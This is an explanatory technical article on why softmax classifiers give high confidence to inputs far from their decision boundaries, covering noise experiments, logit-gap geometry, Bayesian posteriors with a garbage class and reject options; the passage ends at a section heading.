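# Why softmax and fully connected classifiers are confident on inputs far from the decision boundary

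## Classifiers, confidence and inputs that belong to no class

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Most such networks end in a linear layer and a softmax, which turns the layer's raw scores into positive numbers that add to 1. People commonly read the largest number as the classifier's confidence in its answer. This reading is often useful for inputs that resemble the training data, but it can be badly wrong for other inputs. For example, a network trained only on handwritten digits may label random noise a 5 with more than 90% confidence. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) attributes much of this problem to the linear last layer, which makes the network highly confident in regions far from the decision boundary, including regions that contain no data.

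### From pixels to a confidence

The simplest deep classifier is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of fully connected layers with a nonlinear function between them. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) trains a three-layer, 256-unit-wide MLP on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space.

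Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the nonlinear function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, t), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a smoother function of similar shape. The next layer repeats the operation on the outputs of the first. The 256 activations of the last hidden layer form the feature vector z, a point in feature space.

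The output layer, which turns the feature vector z into inputs for the softmax, is linear. It has a weight vector w and a bias b for each class, and the class's raw score, or logit, is w·z + b. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. Habib Zadeh and colleagues point out that almost all modern deep classifiers combine a feature extractor, meant to move the classes apart until flat boundaries can separate them, with a linear classifier. Language models have the same structure, and *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats each token in a model's vocabulary as a class with its own region of feature space.

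The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits are equal. For classes i and j, these points satisfy wᵢ·z + bᵢ = wⱼ·z + bⱼ, the equation of a hyperplane, which is the higher-dimensional version of a flat plane. The boundary therefore consists of flat pieces in feature space, but it can bend in input space because the hidden layers lie between the two.

The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Confidence is the largest probability, here 0.67. If the first logit rises from 2 to 5 and the others stay the same, confidence rises to 0.98, and at a logit of 10 it is 0.9998. On the decision boundary, where the top two logits tie, confidence cannot exceed one half. Hendrycks and Gimpel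 attribute many high-confidence errors to the exponential's fast growth, since a modest increase in one logit can change the whole distribution. The calculation depends only on the differences between the logits and does not use the training data.

### Inputs with no right answer

Classifiers are usually built on the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD).

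*COOkeD* (2025) separates semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where known classes look different because of lighting, style or image quality. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, a badly lit photograph of a 7 is a covariate shift. The right answer is still "7", and *COOkeD* counts such images as in-distribution for detection. A handwritten letter is a semantic shift, because none of the ten digits is the right answer. It is hard to detect ("near-OOD") because it looks so much like the training data. A photograph of a truck differs in both class and appearance, which makes it "far-OOD" and usually easier to detect.

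A garbage input is one that belongs to none of the trained classes, whatever it looks like. Older papers speak of a "rubbish class", and the word was in use by the time of Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, apply the term to degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the categories. They also state what a good classifier should do with one. If each class has its own yes-or-no output, all the outputs should be near zero. If the classifier ends in a softmax, which has to distribute a total of 1, the probabilities should be nearly uniform, about 0.1 for each of ten digits. (The traditional remedy is an extra output for garbage.)

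### Gaussian noise on digit classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in 2014 with random noise, without searching for difficult inputs. They drew 10,000 inputs in which each of the 784 pixel values was an independent sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, fed them to several MNIST classifiers, and counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5.

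Such noise lies well away from the digits. Its expected squared length is 784, so a typical noise vector has a length of about 28. The same paper reports its MNIST attacks on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the longest possible image has every pixel set to 1, which gives it a length of exactly 28. Real digits are mostly blank, so their vectors are much shorter. About half of the noise values are also negative, which is outside the pixel range.

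| Classifier | Noise inputs counted as errors | Average confidence on the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with independent sigmoids | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | undefined |

A maxout network is a deep network whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, which makes it piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. With a softmax output, it gave a confident answer to almost every noise input. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the softmax with ten independent sigmoids, each of which maps one logit to a value between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, the error rate fell by about 30 points, to 68%. The two error rates count slightly different events, because a sigmoid passes 0.5 whenever its logit is positive, while a softmax output passes 0.5 only when its exponential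 exceeds all the others combined. Still, the drop suggests that forcing the probabilities to add to 1 makes the problem worse, and the remaining 68% suggests that this constraint is far from the whole cause.

The softmax regression model in the table has no hidden layers and applies a linear output layer and softmax directly to pixels. It still failed on most of the noise, so depth cannot be the root cause. Goodfellow and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that linear models make more extreme predictions at points far from the training data, and that a larger norm yields more confidence. The RBF network, whose units respond only near a stored centre, made no errors. The deep network did worse than softmax regression, but the two models differ in too many ways for the table to show why.

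The errors were also unevenly spread across the classes. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network erred on 93.4% of 1,000 noise inputs, with an average confidence of 84.4%. It labelled 49.7% of these errors "frog" and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. The noise seems to fall mostly inside a few large decision regions, since random labelling should spread the errors more evenly.

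Later measurements confirm the effect, but its size varies widely. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel's MLP classified Gaussian noise with an average confidence of 91%. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, fed uniform noise to ordinary networks. A ResNet-18, a convolutional network of 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 87.45% confidence on the noise, compared with 97.98% on real test images. LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, averaged only 27.20% on the noise. Random noise therefore does not always produce high confidence, but a deliberate search can still find inputs that do. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, found almost blank "fooling images" that two much larger classifiers labelled with near-certainty.

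### Misleading numbers can still rank well

Even if a classifier is highly confident on outliers, its confidence can still help detect them if it is usually higher on in-distribution inputs. The usual measure of detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of true detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random outlier as more suspicious than a random in-distribution input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

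AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can be high even when a classifier is overconfident. Suppose a classifier gives every real digit 0.999 and every noise image 0.99. Its AUROC is 1, because low confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but 0.99 is far too high for noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a milder version of this on MNIST. Gaussian noise received 91% average confidence, but the AUROC was 0.90. For uniform noise the figures were 83% and 0.99. Typeface characters from a set called notMNIST were harder to separate from the digits, at 92% and 0.85. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are poor as direct estimates of confidence but surprisingly good for ranking. Any claim that a method fixes overconfidence therefore has to specify whether it improves the confidence values or the ranking.

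### Adversarial examples and miscalibration

Two better-known failures also produce confident mistakes, and the literature often discusses them together with garbage inputs.

An adversarial example is a valid input with a small change chosen to make the classifier err. A handwritten 3 changed this way still looks like a 3 to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues also attribute these errors to linearity. If an attacker can change each of n pixels by at most ε, and the weights have average magnitude m, the attacker can shift a linear score by up to εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large even when each change is small. With ε = 0.25, the attack in their 2014 experiments made a shallow softmax classifier err on 99.9% of the MNIST test set, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

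An adversarial example, however, starts from a valid image and exploits a decision boundary close to it in input space, whereas the Gaussian noise in the experiment starts far from any valid image and needs no nearby boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how close the boundary was to 100 correctly classified test images. Around each image, they searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was near. They found that throughout large subspaces the boundary was only marginally farther away than at its closest point.

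A good score at detecting either outliers or adversarial images is weak evidence of a good score on the other. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that softmax confidence detected outliers from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with an AUROC of 0.890. On adversarial images, the AUROC fell to 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023 as the permitted change per pixel grew from 2/255 to 4/255 and 8/255. These values are below the chance level of 0.5 because the attack optimises for high confidence, so the attacked images tended to receive more confidence than the clean ones.

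Miscalibration concerns ordinary test data. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) writes this condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the true label and P̂ is the confidence. Real networks deviate from this condition by varying amounts. The ten-class image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean confidence of 98.1% on familiar images but an accuracy of 92.4%, a difference of 5.7 percentage points.

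That is a much smaller problem than 92.8% confidence on noise, and it has a simple partial remedy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends temperature scaling, which rescales all the logits by one number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes choosing that number using a held-out portion of the training data, which carries no information about noise. Calibration is an average over a particular distribution, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on test digits and still give 0.99 confidence to every garbage input. Garbage inputs also have no true label Y, so no prediction can be correct. The only confidence that would match the accuracy is zero, which a softmax cannot output.

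### Three questions about one number

Explaining why a classifier is confident on an input that belongs to no class involves three separate questions: whether the input is far from the training data in input space, whether its feature vector is far from the decision boundary, and whether the confidence score reflects either distance. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these for an explanation of the whole result.

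Salehi and colleagues note that a sample may deviate little from the others in raw pixels but a great deal in the representation a network has learned. The reverse also seems to happen. Uniform noise is far from any digit in input space, but it did not produce a large gap between logits in the LeNet that Tang and colleagues tested. The average confidence on the noise was about 0.27. At that level, with ten classes, the runner-up must have a probability of at least 0.08, so the top two logits differ by no more than about 1.2.

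A confidence score can also track distance from the decision boundary while ignoring distance from the training data. Habib Zadeh and colleagues trained a small MLP with one hidden layer on a two-dimensional toy problem with three classes, and rejected every point with a softmax confidence below 0.9. This rule rejected points that were ambiguous between classes, but not the large empty regions away from the data.

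In the noise experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues used inputs that were far from the data by construction and measured the final score, but they did not report where the feature vectors were. This hardly matters for softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, so its feature vector is the input itself. But for the maxout network, we can't tell how much of the confidence came from the last layer rather than the earlier ones.

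## How distance from a hyperplane sets confidence in the last layer

The last layer is simple enough that we can use algebra to find exactly which positions in feature space give high confidence. For any two classes, the confidence in one over the other depends on the distance of z from the hyperplane between them, multiplied by a constant that depends on the weights.

### From logit gap to distance

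Subtracting the logit of class j from the logit of class i gives the logit gap:

gap = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The gap is zero on the hyperplane between the two classes, positive on the side of class i and negative on the side of class j. The vector wᵢ − wⱼ is perpendicular to this hyperplane, so the shortest path from the hyperplane to z runs along it. Call the starting point of that path p and its length d, with a minus sign if z is on the side of class j. Then

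z = p + d (wᵢ − wⱼ) / ||wᵢ − wⱼ||

Putting this expression into the gap leaves a single term. The part that contains p is zero, because p lies on the hyperplane, and the dot product of wᵢ − wⱼ with itself is its squared length. Therefore

gap = ||wᵢ − wⱼ|| × d

Suppose wᵢ − wⱼ is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, and bᵢ − bⱼ is −1. At z = (3, 1) the logit gap is 3.6 + 1.6 − 1 = 4.2, so z lies 4.2/2 = 2.1 from the hyperplane. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (Demirel, Fumero and Locatello, 2024) gives a formula for the nearest point on the hyperplane, which here is (1.74, −0.68).

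*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) divides the gap between logits i and j by ||wᵢ − wⱼ|| to get the distance to the boundary between those classes. This adds almost no computation, because the network has already computed the logits. The paper's CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without the distance calculation, whereas an iterative search for the boundary took 992.2 milliseconds.

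### Confidence with two classes

With only two classes, the probability of class 1 simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), the sigmoid of the gap. Confidence is therefore the sigmoid of the product of ||w₁ − w₂|| and the distance from the boundary. If ||w₁ − w₂|| is 2, a feature vector at distance 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.731. At distance 1 the confidence is 0.881, at distance 2 it is 0.982, and at distance 5 it is 0.99995.

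To get confidence c, an input must be ln(c / (1 − c)) / ||w₁ − w₂|| from the boundary. With the same weights, the distance is 1.10 for a confidence of 0.9, 2.30 for 0.99 and 3.45 for 0.999, so each further nine adds only about 1.15. Doubling all the weights and biases doesn't move the boundary but halves these distances, so growth of the weights during training can make the classifier more confident at the same distance.

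Points with equal confidence form hyperplanes parallel to the boundary. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, prove this for two opposite weight vectors, although the formula above requires only the difference between the weight vectors. The low-confidence region is a slab of fixed width around the boundary, and every point on either side of the slab, however far away, has high confidence.

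### More than two classes

With K classes, the confidence in the winning class i is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−||wᵢ − wⱼ|| dᵢⱼ))

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes and dᵢⱼ is the distance of z from the hyperplane between i and j. Each rival class adds one term, which shrinks exponentially with distance. If every gap is at least g, the confidence is at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−g)). A smallest gap of 4.39 therefore guarantees a confidence of 0.9 with ten classes. With 1,000 classes the same guarantee takes a gap of 9.10, only about twice as much, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of K.

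Low confidence is therefore possible only in strips around the hyperplanes, where at least one logit gap is small. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, looks instead for regions unknown to a model where its confidence is guaranteed to be high.

Class i wins at the points that lie on its side of all K − 1 hyperplanes. This region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because each gap changes linearly along the line and a gap that is positive at both ends is positive in between. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) proves this for the last layer. Liu and Qin call the regions non-convex in general, but this conflicts with their own proof, which defines each region by these same linear inequalities. A convex region is also a single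 connected piece, so each class has at most one region, and some classes may have none (*Data-Free/Data-Sparse Softmax Parameter Estimation with Structured Class Geometries*, 2018).

None of this holds in input space. Tětková and colleagues note that a deep network's decision regions can be non-convex or disconnected in that space. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of input-space boundaries and found that they curved both inward and outward at every point examined.

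If all biases are zero, multiplying z by a positive number multiplies every gap between logits by that number, so the class with the largest logit stays the same. Each class's region is then a cone with its tip at the origin. Biases allow other shapes, including bounded ones. Suppose the feature space has one dimension and three classes have the logits z, −z and 1. The third class has the largest logit only between −1 and 1, where its confidence peaks at 0.58, and every point farther out is assigned to one of the other two classes.

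### Three classes in a plane

The smallest example that shows the whole pattern has two features and three classes. The weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart, and there are no biases. Each class has the largest logit in a 120° wedge centred on its weight vector, and the difference between any two weight vectors has length √3, or about 1.73.

At radius r along w₁, the logits are r, −r/2 and −r/2. The gap between the first logit and each of the others is 1.5r, so the confidence in class 1 is 1 / (1 + 2 exp(−1.5r)). Along a ray 10° from the boundary between classes 1 and 2, the gap to class 2 is only 0.30r and the gap to class 3 is 1.63r.

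| Radius | Confidence along a weight vector | Confidence 10° from a boundary | Confidence on a boundary | Share of directions with confidence below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.71 | 0.497 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.9999994 | 0.95 | 0.500 | 12% |
| 30 | above 0.9999999 | 0.9999 | 0.500 | 4% |

Moving an input from radius 1 to radius 30 along the same direction increases its distance from the boundary from 0.17 to 5.2, so a classification that was almost ambiguous becomes nearly certain.

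Real networks learn something close to this arrangement. Pearce and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a regularised version of the usual training loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and are evenly spread, and the biases are zero. In 2021 they inspected the last layers of several image classifiers with between 2 and 1,000 classes. The biases were small, the weight vectors had similar lengths and the angles between them were roughly even, although related classes such as dog breeds had somewhat similar weight vectors. In the ideal arrangement with ten classes and weight vectors of length 1, confidence along a weight vector rises from 0.25 at radius 1 to 0.76 at radius 3 and 0.9999 at radius 10.

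In the three-class example, the points with confidence below 0.9 form three strips that meet at the origin. No point within 1.93 of the origin reaches 0.9, because all three classes have non-negligible probability there. Farther out, the third class's probability becomes negligible, and the edges of each strip approach a distance of 1.27 from the decision boundary. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* proves that, for any number of classes, the strips straighten and approach a constant width, except near places where boundaries meet.

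The distance formula can underestimate how far a point is from another class. In the example, the point at radius 10 that lies in class 1, 10° from the boundary with class 2, is 9.4 from the hyperplane between classes 1 and 3. But the nearest point on that hyperplane is inside class 2's wedge, and the nearest point of class 3's wedge is the origin, at a distance of 10. Liu and Qin prove that the formula is exact for the nearest hyperplane and a lower bound for the others. With many classes, some pairs of classes may not share a boundary. Yousefzadeh suggests that a model trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, may have a boundary between two kinds of fish but none between planes and alligators.

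### Why low confidence becomes rare far out

The strips keep the same width while the circle around the origin grows. At radius r, a strip that extends a distance h on each side of a boundary covers an angle of arcsin(h/r) on each side. With h = 1.27, that angle is 7.3° at radius 10 and 0.73° at radius 100. The share of directions with confidence below 0.9 therefore falls from 12% to 1.2%.

The argument works in any number of dimensions. K classes have K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and a point can have low confidence only if it lies in the strip of at least one pair. At radius r, a direction falls inside a given strip only if the cosine of its angle to the perpendicular is less than h/r in absolute value. As r grows, the fraction of directions that fall in at least one strip therefore approaches zero. Biases shift the strips but don't change this result. The argument requires only that no two classes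 have identical weight vectors, because the gap between two such classes would be the same everywhere.

Liu and Qin prove a related result for an idealised, symmetrical set of classes. The average distance from points on a sphere around the mean feature vector to the nearest boundary increases with the sphere's radius, r. With three classes, this average is about 0.48r. They also observed that in a trained network, the average distance to the boundaries grew as features moved away from the training mean, for both familiar images and outliers.

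How far out a random point must be before it is likely to fall outside the strip depends on the number of features. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. With 512 features, the size of ResNet-18's last hidden layer, the typical cosine is about 0.044, so a random point at radius 10 lies only about 0.44 from a given hyperplane through the origin. A strip with h = 1.27 contains more than 99% of directions at that radius, about 23% at radius 100, and 2.3% at radius 1,000. These percentages do not give the probability that a real outlier will receive high confidence, because a trained network's hidden layers send inputs to particular parts of feature space, not in random directions.

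### Feature norm as an inverse temperature

The dot product in each logit can be split into lengths and an angle:

logitᵢ = ||wᵢ|| ||z|| cos θᵢ + bᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between z and wᵢ. Without biases, the feature norm ||z|| multiplies every logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, so the feature norm plays the part of 1/T. A long feature vector acts like a low temperature and concentrates the probability on one class.

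Doubling z turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example into 4, 2 and 0, and raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. Multiplying z by five gives logits of 10, 5 and 0 and a confidence of 0.993. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proves that multiplying all logits by a number above 1 never changes the predicted class and never lowers its confidence. Ordinary temperature scaling applies one T to all inputs, whereas each input has its own feature norm, so an outlier with a large norm gets extra confidence. However, outliers in image benchmarks tend to have smaller norms than familiar images, which tends to lower their confidence.

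The angle decides the class only if the weight vectors have equal lengths. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) points out that classes with larger weight vectors tend to have larger decision regions. Suppose w₁ has length 2, w₂ has length 1 and the two are at right angles. A feature vector 50° from w₁ and 40° from w₂ points more towards w₂, but its logits are 1.29 and 0.77 times its norm, so the classifier predicts class 1.

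### When moving away does not raise confidence

Confidence on a decision boundary is at most one half at every radius. In the three-class example, it rises along the boundary from one third at the origin towards one half, as the third class's probability falls towards zero. Where all K logits are equal, confidence is 1/K at every radius.

Moving parallel to a boundary also has little effect on confidence once the other classes' logits are well below the top two. In the same example, a point 0.5 from a boundary has a confidence of 0.70 at both radius 10 and radius 1,000. A point can therefore be arbitrarily far from the training data and still be classified with low confidence.

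Many directions are parallel to every boundary at once. With ten classes, the weight differences span at most nine dimensions, so a 512-dimensional feature vector z can move any distance in at least 503 dimensions without changing any probability. Yousefzadeh uses this redundancy to project the 1,536 features of a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, down to 1,000 dimensions that yield the same logits.

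Biases create another exception, because they do not grow with z, so moving away from the origin can lower confidence at first. Suppose a two-class model has one feature, x, and the logit for class 1 minus the logit for class 2 is 2x − 4. At x = 0 the model predicts class 2 with a confidence of 0.982. Confidence falls to 0.5 at the boundary, x = 2, then rises to 0.998 for class 1 at x = 5. Pearce and colleagues' proof that confidence rises with the feature norm omits biases, and it also needs the exception for exact ties.

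### The largest logit is not the distance

Class i's logit, wᵢ·z + bᵢ, is proportional to the distance of z from the hyperplane where that logit is zero. This hyperplane is generally not a decision boundary, so the common shorthand that the largest logit is proportional to the distance from the decision boundary generally doesn't hold. It does hold for two classes with opposite weight vectors and no biases, because each logit is then the negative of the other and the gap between them is twice the larger one.

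With three classes, a larger top logit no longer guarantees higher confidence. In the example above, a point at radius 10 on a boundary has a largest logit of 5 and a confidence of 0.5. A point at radius 3 along a weight vector has a largest logit of 3, but its confidence is 0.978 because it lies 2.6 from the nearest boundary. *Improving Training and Inference of Face Recognition Models via Random Temperature Scaling* (2022) compares the scores (2.1, 1.0, 0.6) and (2.1, 2.0, 1.3), which have the same maximum. Softmax gives the first set a confidence of 0.64 and the second 0.42, because the gap between the top two scores is 1.1 in the first set and 0.1 in the second.

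Adding the same vector v to the weight vector of every class adds v·z to every logit. This can give the largest logit any value without changing the boundaries or the probabilities, so the softmax probabilities do not depend on the absolute level of the logits. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two images to which a ResNet-56 assigned confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first correctly but ranked the true class of the second only 27th. The logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which almost equals the largest logit at such high confidence, was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second.

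The logit gap between the predicted class and a rival is proportional to the input's distance from the hyperplane between them, but the ratio is the norm of their weight difference, which can vary from pair to pair. Suppose one rival has a gap of 1.5 and a weight-difference norm of 1, while another has a gap of 2 and a norm of 4. The first rival's hyperplane is 1.5 away and the second's is only 0.5 away, but the first rival is the runner-up and gets more probability because softmax depends on the gaps.

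### No term for the training data

The training data influences the weights and biases, but the formula for confidence has no term for how far z is from any training example.

Suppose that, in the three-class example, the training features of class 1 cluster tightly at radius 3 along the class's weight vector, where the confidence is 0.978. A point at radius 10 in the same direction is 7 units from the cluster and has confidence 0.9999994, while a point at radius 1 is only 2 units from the cluster and has confidence 0.691. The point at radius 30, 10° from the boundary, is about 28 units from the cluster and 50° away from it in direction, but its confidence is still higher than the cluster's, at 0.9999.

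The direction in which confidence rises fastest confirms this. Pearce and colleagues show that, at any point z, it is a weighted sum of the differences wᵢ − wⱼ. They also derive the direction in which a density score rises fastest, where the score estimates how common feature vectors like z were in training. That direction depends on z − μ, where μ is the centre of a training cluster, so the density score falls as z moves away from the clusters in any direction.

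Softmax confidence and density scores therefore detect different outliers. If a detector must accept 95% of familiar inputs, it can use softmax confidence to flag an outlier only if the outlier lies, roughly speaking, closer to a decision boundary than 95% of the training data. A density score can flag any outlier that lies outside the training clusters. Familiar images tend to lie farther from the boundaries than outliers do, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes, but the last layer does not guarantee this.

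Test accuracy is a poor guide to how a classifier treats points far from its training data. A rule based on distance to the training data and a rule based on hyperplanes treat such points very differently, but they can be about equally accurate on familiar images. Yousefzadeh assigned each CIFAR-10 test image to the class whose region of feature space, made up of its training features and all the points between them, was nearest. This rule was 94.35% accurate, compared with 94.37% for the ordinary softmax output of the same ResNet.

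## Why the softmax probability assumes a known class

For some data, near-certainty is exactly the right probability even at a point far from all training data. Bayes' rule shows when this happens, and also that the probability leaves out the possibility that the input belongs to none of the known classes.

### From Bayes' rule to a linear logit gap

Suppose class k produces inputs with density p(x | k), and a fraction P(k) of all inputs come from that class. This fraction is the class's prior probability. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability that an observed x came from class k:

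P(k | x) = p(x | k) P(k) / p(x)

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the overall density of inputs at x. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, calculates it by summing p(x | k) P(k) over the network's classes, which makes the posteriors add to 1. The sum has no term for inputs from outside these classes, so the calculation assumes that every input belongs to one of them.

Bishop then considers two Gaussian classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variance σ². Dividing one posterior by the other removes p(x), and the logarithm of the ratio (the log-odds) is

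[(x − μ₂)² − (x − μ₁)²] / 2σ² + ln(P(1)/P(2))

The x² terms cancel because the two classes have the same variance, which leaves

(μ₁ − μ₂)x / σ² − (μ₁² − μ₂²) / 2σ² + ln(P(1)/P(2))

This is a constant times x plus another constant, which is the same form as the logit gap in a linear layer.

The result extends to K classes and many features. If the classes share a covariance matrix Σ, the weight vector for class c is Σ⁻¹μ_c and its bias is −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + ln P(c), as *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) sets out. A softmax with these weights and biases gives the exact posterior, however far x is from the data.

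Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, reason in reverse from this equivalence that a trained network's features might also follow Gaussians with a shared covariance. This inference is weaker because a softmax determines only the ratios between the classes' contributions to the density at x. Dividing every class's density at x by a billion would leave the posterior unchanged, so even a perfect posterior carries no information about how common x is.

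### Two classes at −1 and +1

If two equally common Gaussian classes have means −1 and +1 and variance 1, the log-odds in favour of the class at +1 are 2x. At x = 10 they equal 20, so the posterior for that class is 1 / (1 + exp(−20)), or about 1 − 2×10⁻⁹.

The same point is nine standard deviations from the nearer class's mean. That class's density there is exp(−9²/2) / √(2π), or about 10⁻¹⁸, compared with 0.40 at its mean. The other class's density there is about 2×10⁻²⁷. The posterior is extreme because the nearer class is almost 500 million times more likely than the other to produce an input near 10. But the nearer class would produce a value of 10 or more only about once in 10¹⁹ draws, so neither class is a plausible source if there is any reasonable alternative.

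The density alone can't give the probability that the input is garbage, because its value depends on the units of x. Expressing x in units a thousand times smaller would divide the density by a thousand. Calculating that probability requires a second density to compare with the first.

### Adding a garbage component

Suppose 1% of inputs come from a third source, a broad Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the two classes split the other 99% equally.

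| x | Confidence with two classes only | Density of the class at +1 | Probability of garbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.40 | 0.18% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.054 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00013 | 84% |
| 10 | 1 − 2×10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | above 99.9999% |

At x = 1, adding the garbage component lowers the probability of the nearer class only from 0.881 to 0.879. Garbage becomes the most probable source at about x = 4.55. At x = 10, the two known classes together have a probability of only 2×10⁻¹⁵.

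Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, writes the combined result as a product:

P(class i | x) = P(class i | x, known class) × P(known class | x)

An ordinary softmax estimates only the first factor. At x = 10, that factor is almost 1 for the nearer class, but the second factor is 2×10⁻¹⁵. A softmax output can therefore be close to 1 even when the input is almost certainly garbage.

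This result depends on assumptions about the garbage, but not much on its prior. Reducing the prior from 1% to 0.01% only moves the crossover from 4.55 to 5.69. At x = 10, the nearer class would be more probable than garbage only if the garbage prior were below about 2×10⁻¹⁷.

The garbage component's width matters much more. If its standard deviation were 1, it would be a third class with the same variance as the others, and its probability at x = 10 would be about 0.00015%. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) combine a classifier with Gaussian mixtures for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They prove that confidence approaches 1/K far from the training data under a similar condition, that every unfamiliar component is broader than every familiar one. A linear layer acting directly on x couldn't reproduce the broad component in the table,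 because unequal variances leave an x² term in the log-odds.

Ordinary training data doesn't supply the garbage's prior, centre or width. For this reason, Dalitz (2009) argues in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* that "unknown" can't simply be one more class in the standard model. Training on examples of garbage supplies a distribution only for the kinds of garbage in those examples. Smyth considers choosing a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed" and uses a flat density over a bounded range of feature values.

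That rough choice was still useful. In the early 1990s, Smyth monitored a 34-metre spacecraft-tracking antenna in California with a small network trained to recognise normal operation and three common faults. In one test, a version with an added "unknown" state assigned about two minutes of data to it. Smyth later found large transients of unknown origin in the sensor records. Without the density model, the system still detected an abnormality but classified it as one of the three known faults.

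### Rejecting for ambiguity

A classifier with a reject option can withhold its answer. Chow (1957) analysed this option for machines that read printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c and a correct answer has no loss. Choosing the most probable class has an expected loss of 1 minus that class's posterior probability, so rejecting has a lower expected loss whenever the largest posterior is below 1 − c. This is now called Chow's rule, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still gives it as the optimal rule. Dalitz notes that it also rejects the fewest inputs for a given error rate.

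The optimality depends on knowing all the classes and their probabilities. Dalitz points out that under this assumption, ambiguity is the only reason to reject an input.

If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, Chow's rule accepts an input only when its highest posterior is at least 0.9. With only the two classes at −1 and +1, it rejects every x between −1.10 and 1.10. This range contains both class means and about 52% of inputs from the two classes, because the classes overlap so much. But the rule accepts x = 10, and a threshold high enough to reject that point would also reject practically every input from the two classes.

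Chow's rule fails here because the list of classes is incomplete. If the posterior includes the garbage component, the same 0.9 threshold accepts the class at +1 only for x between about 1.1 and 3.9.

### Rejecting for lack of data

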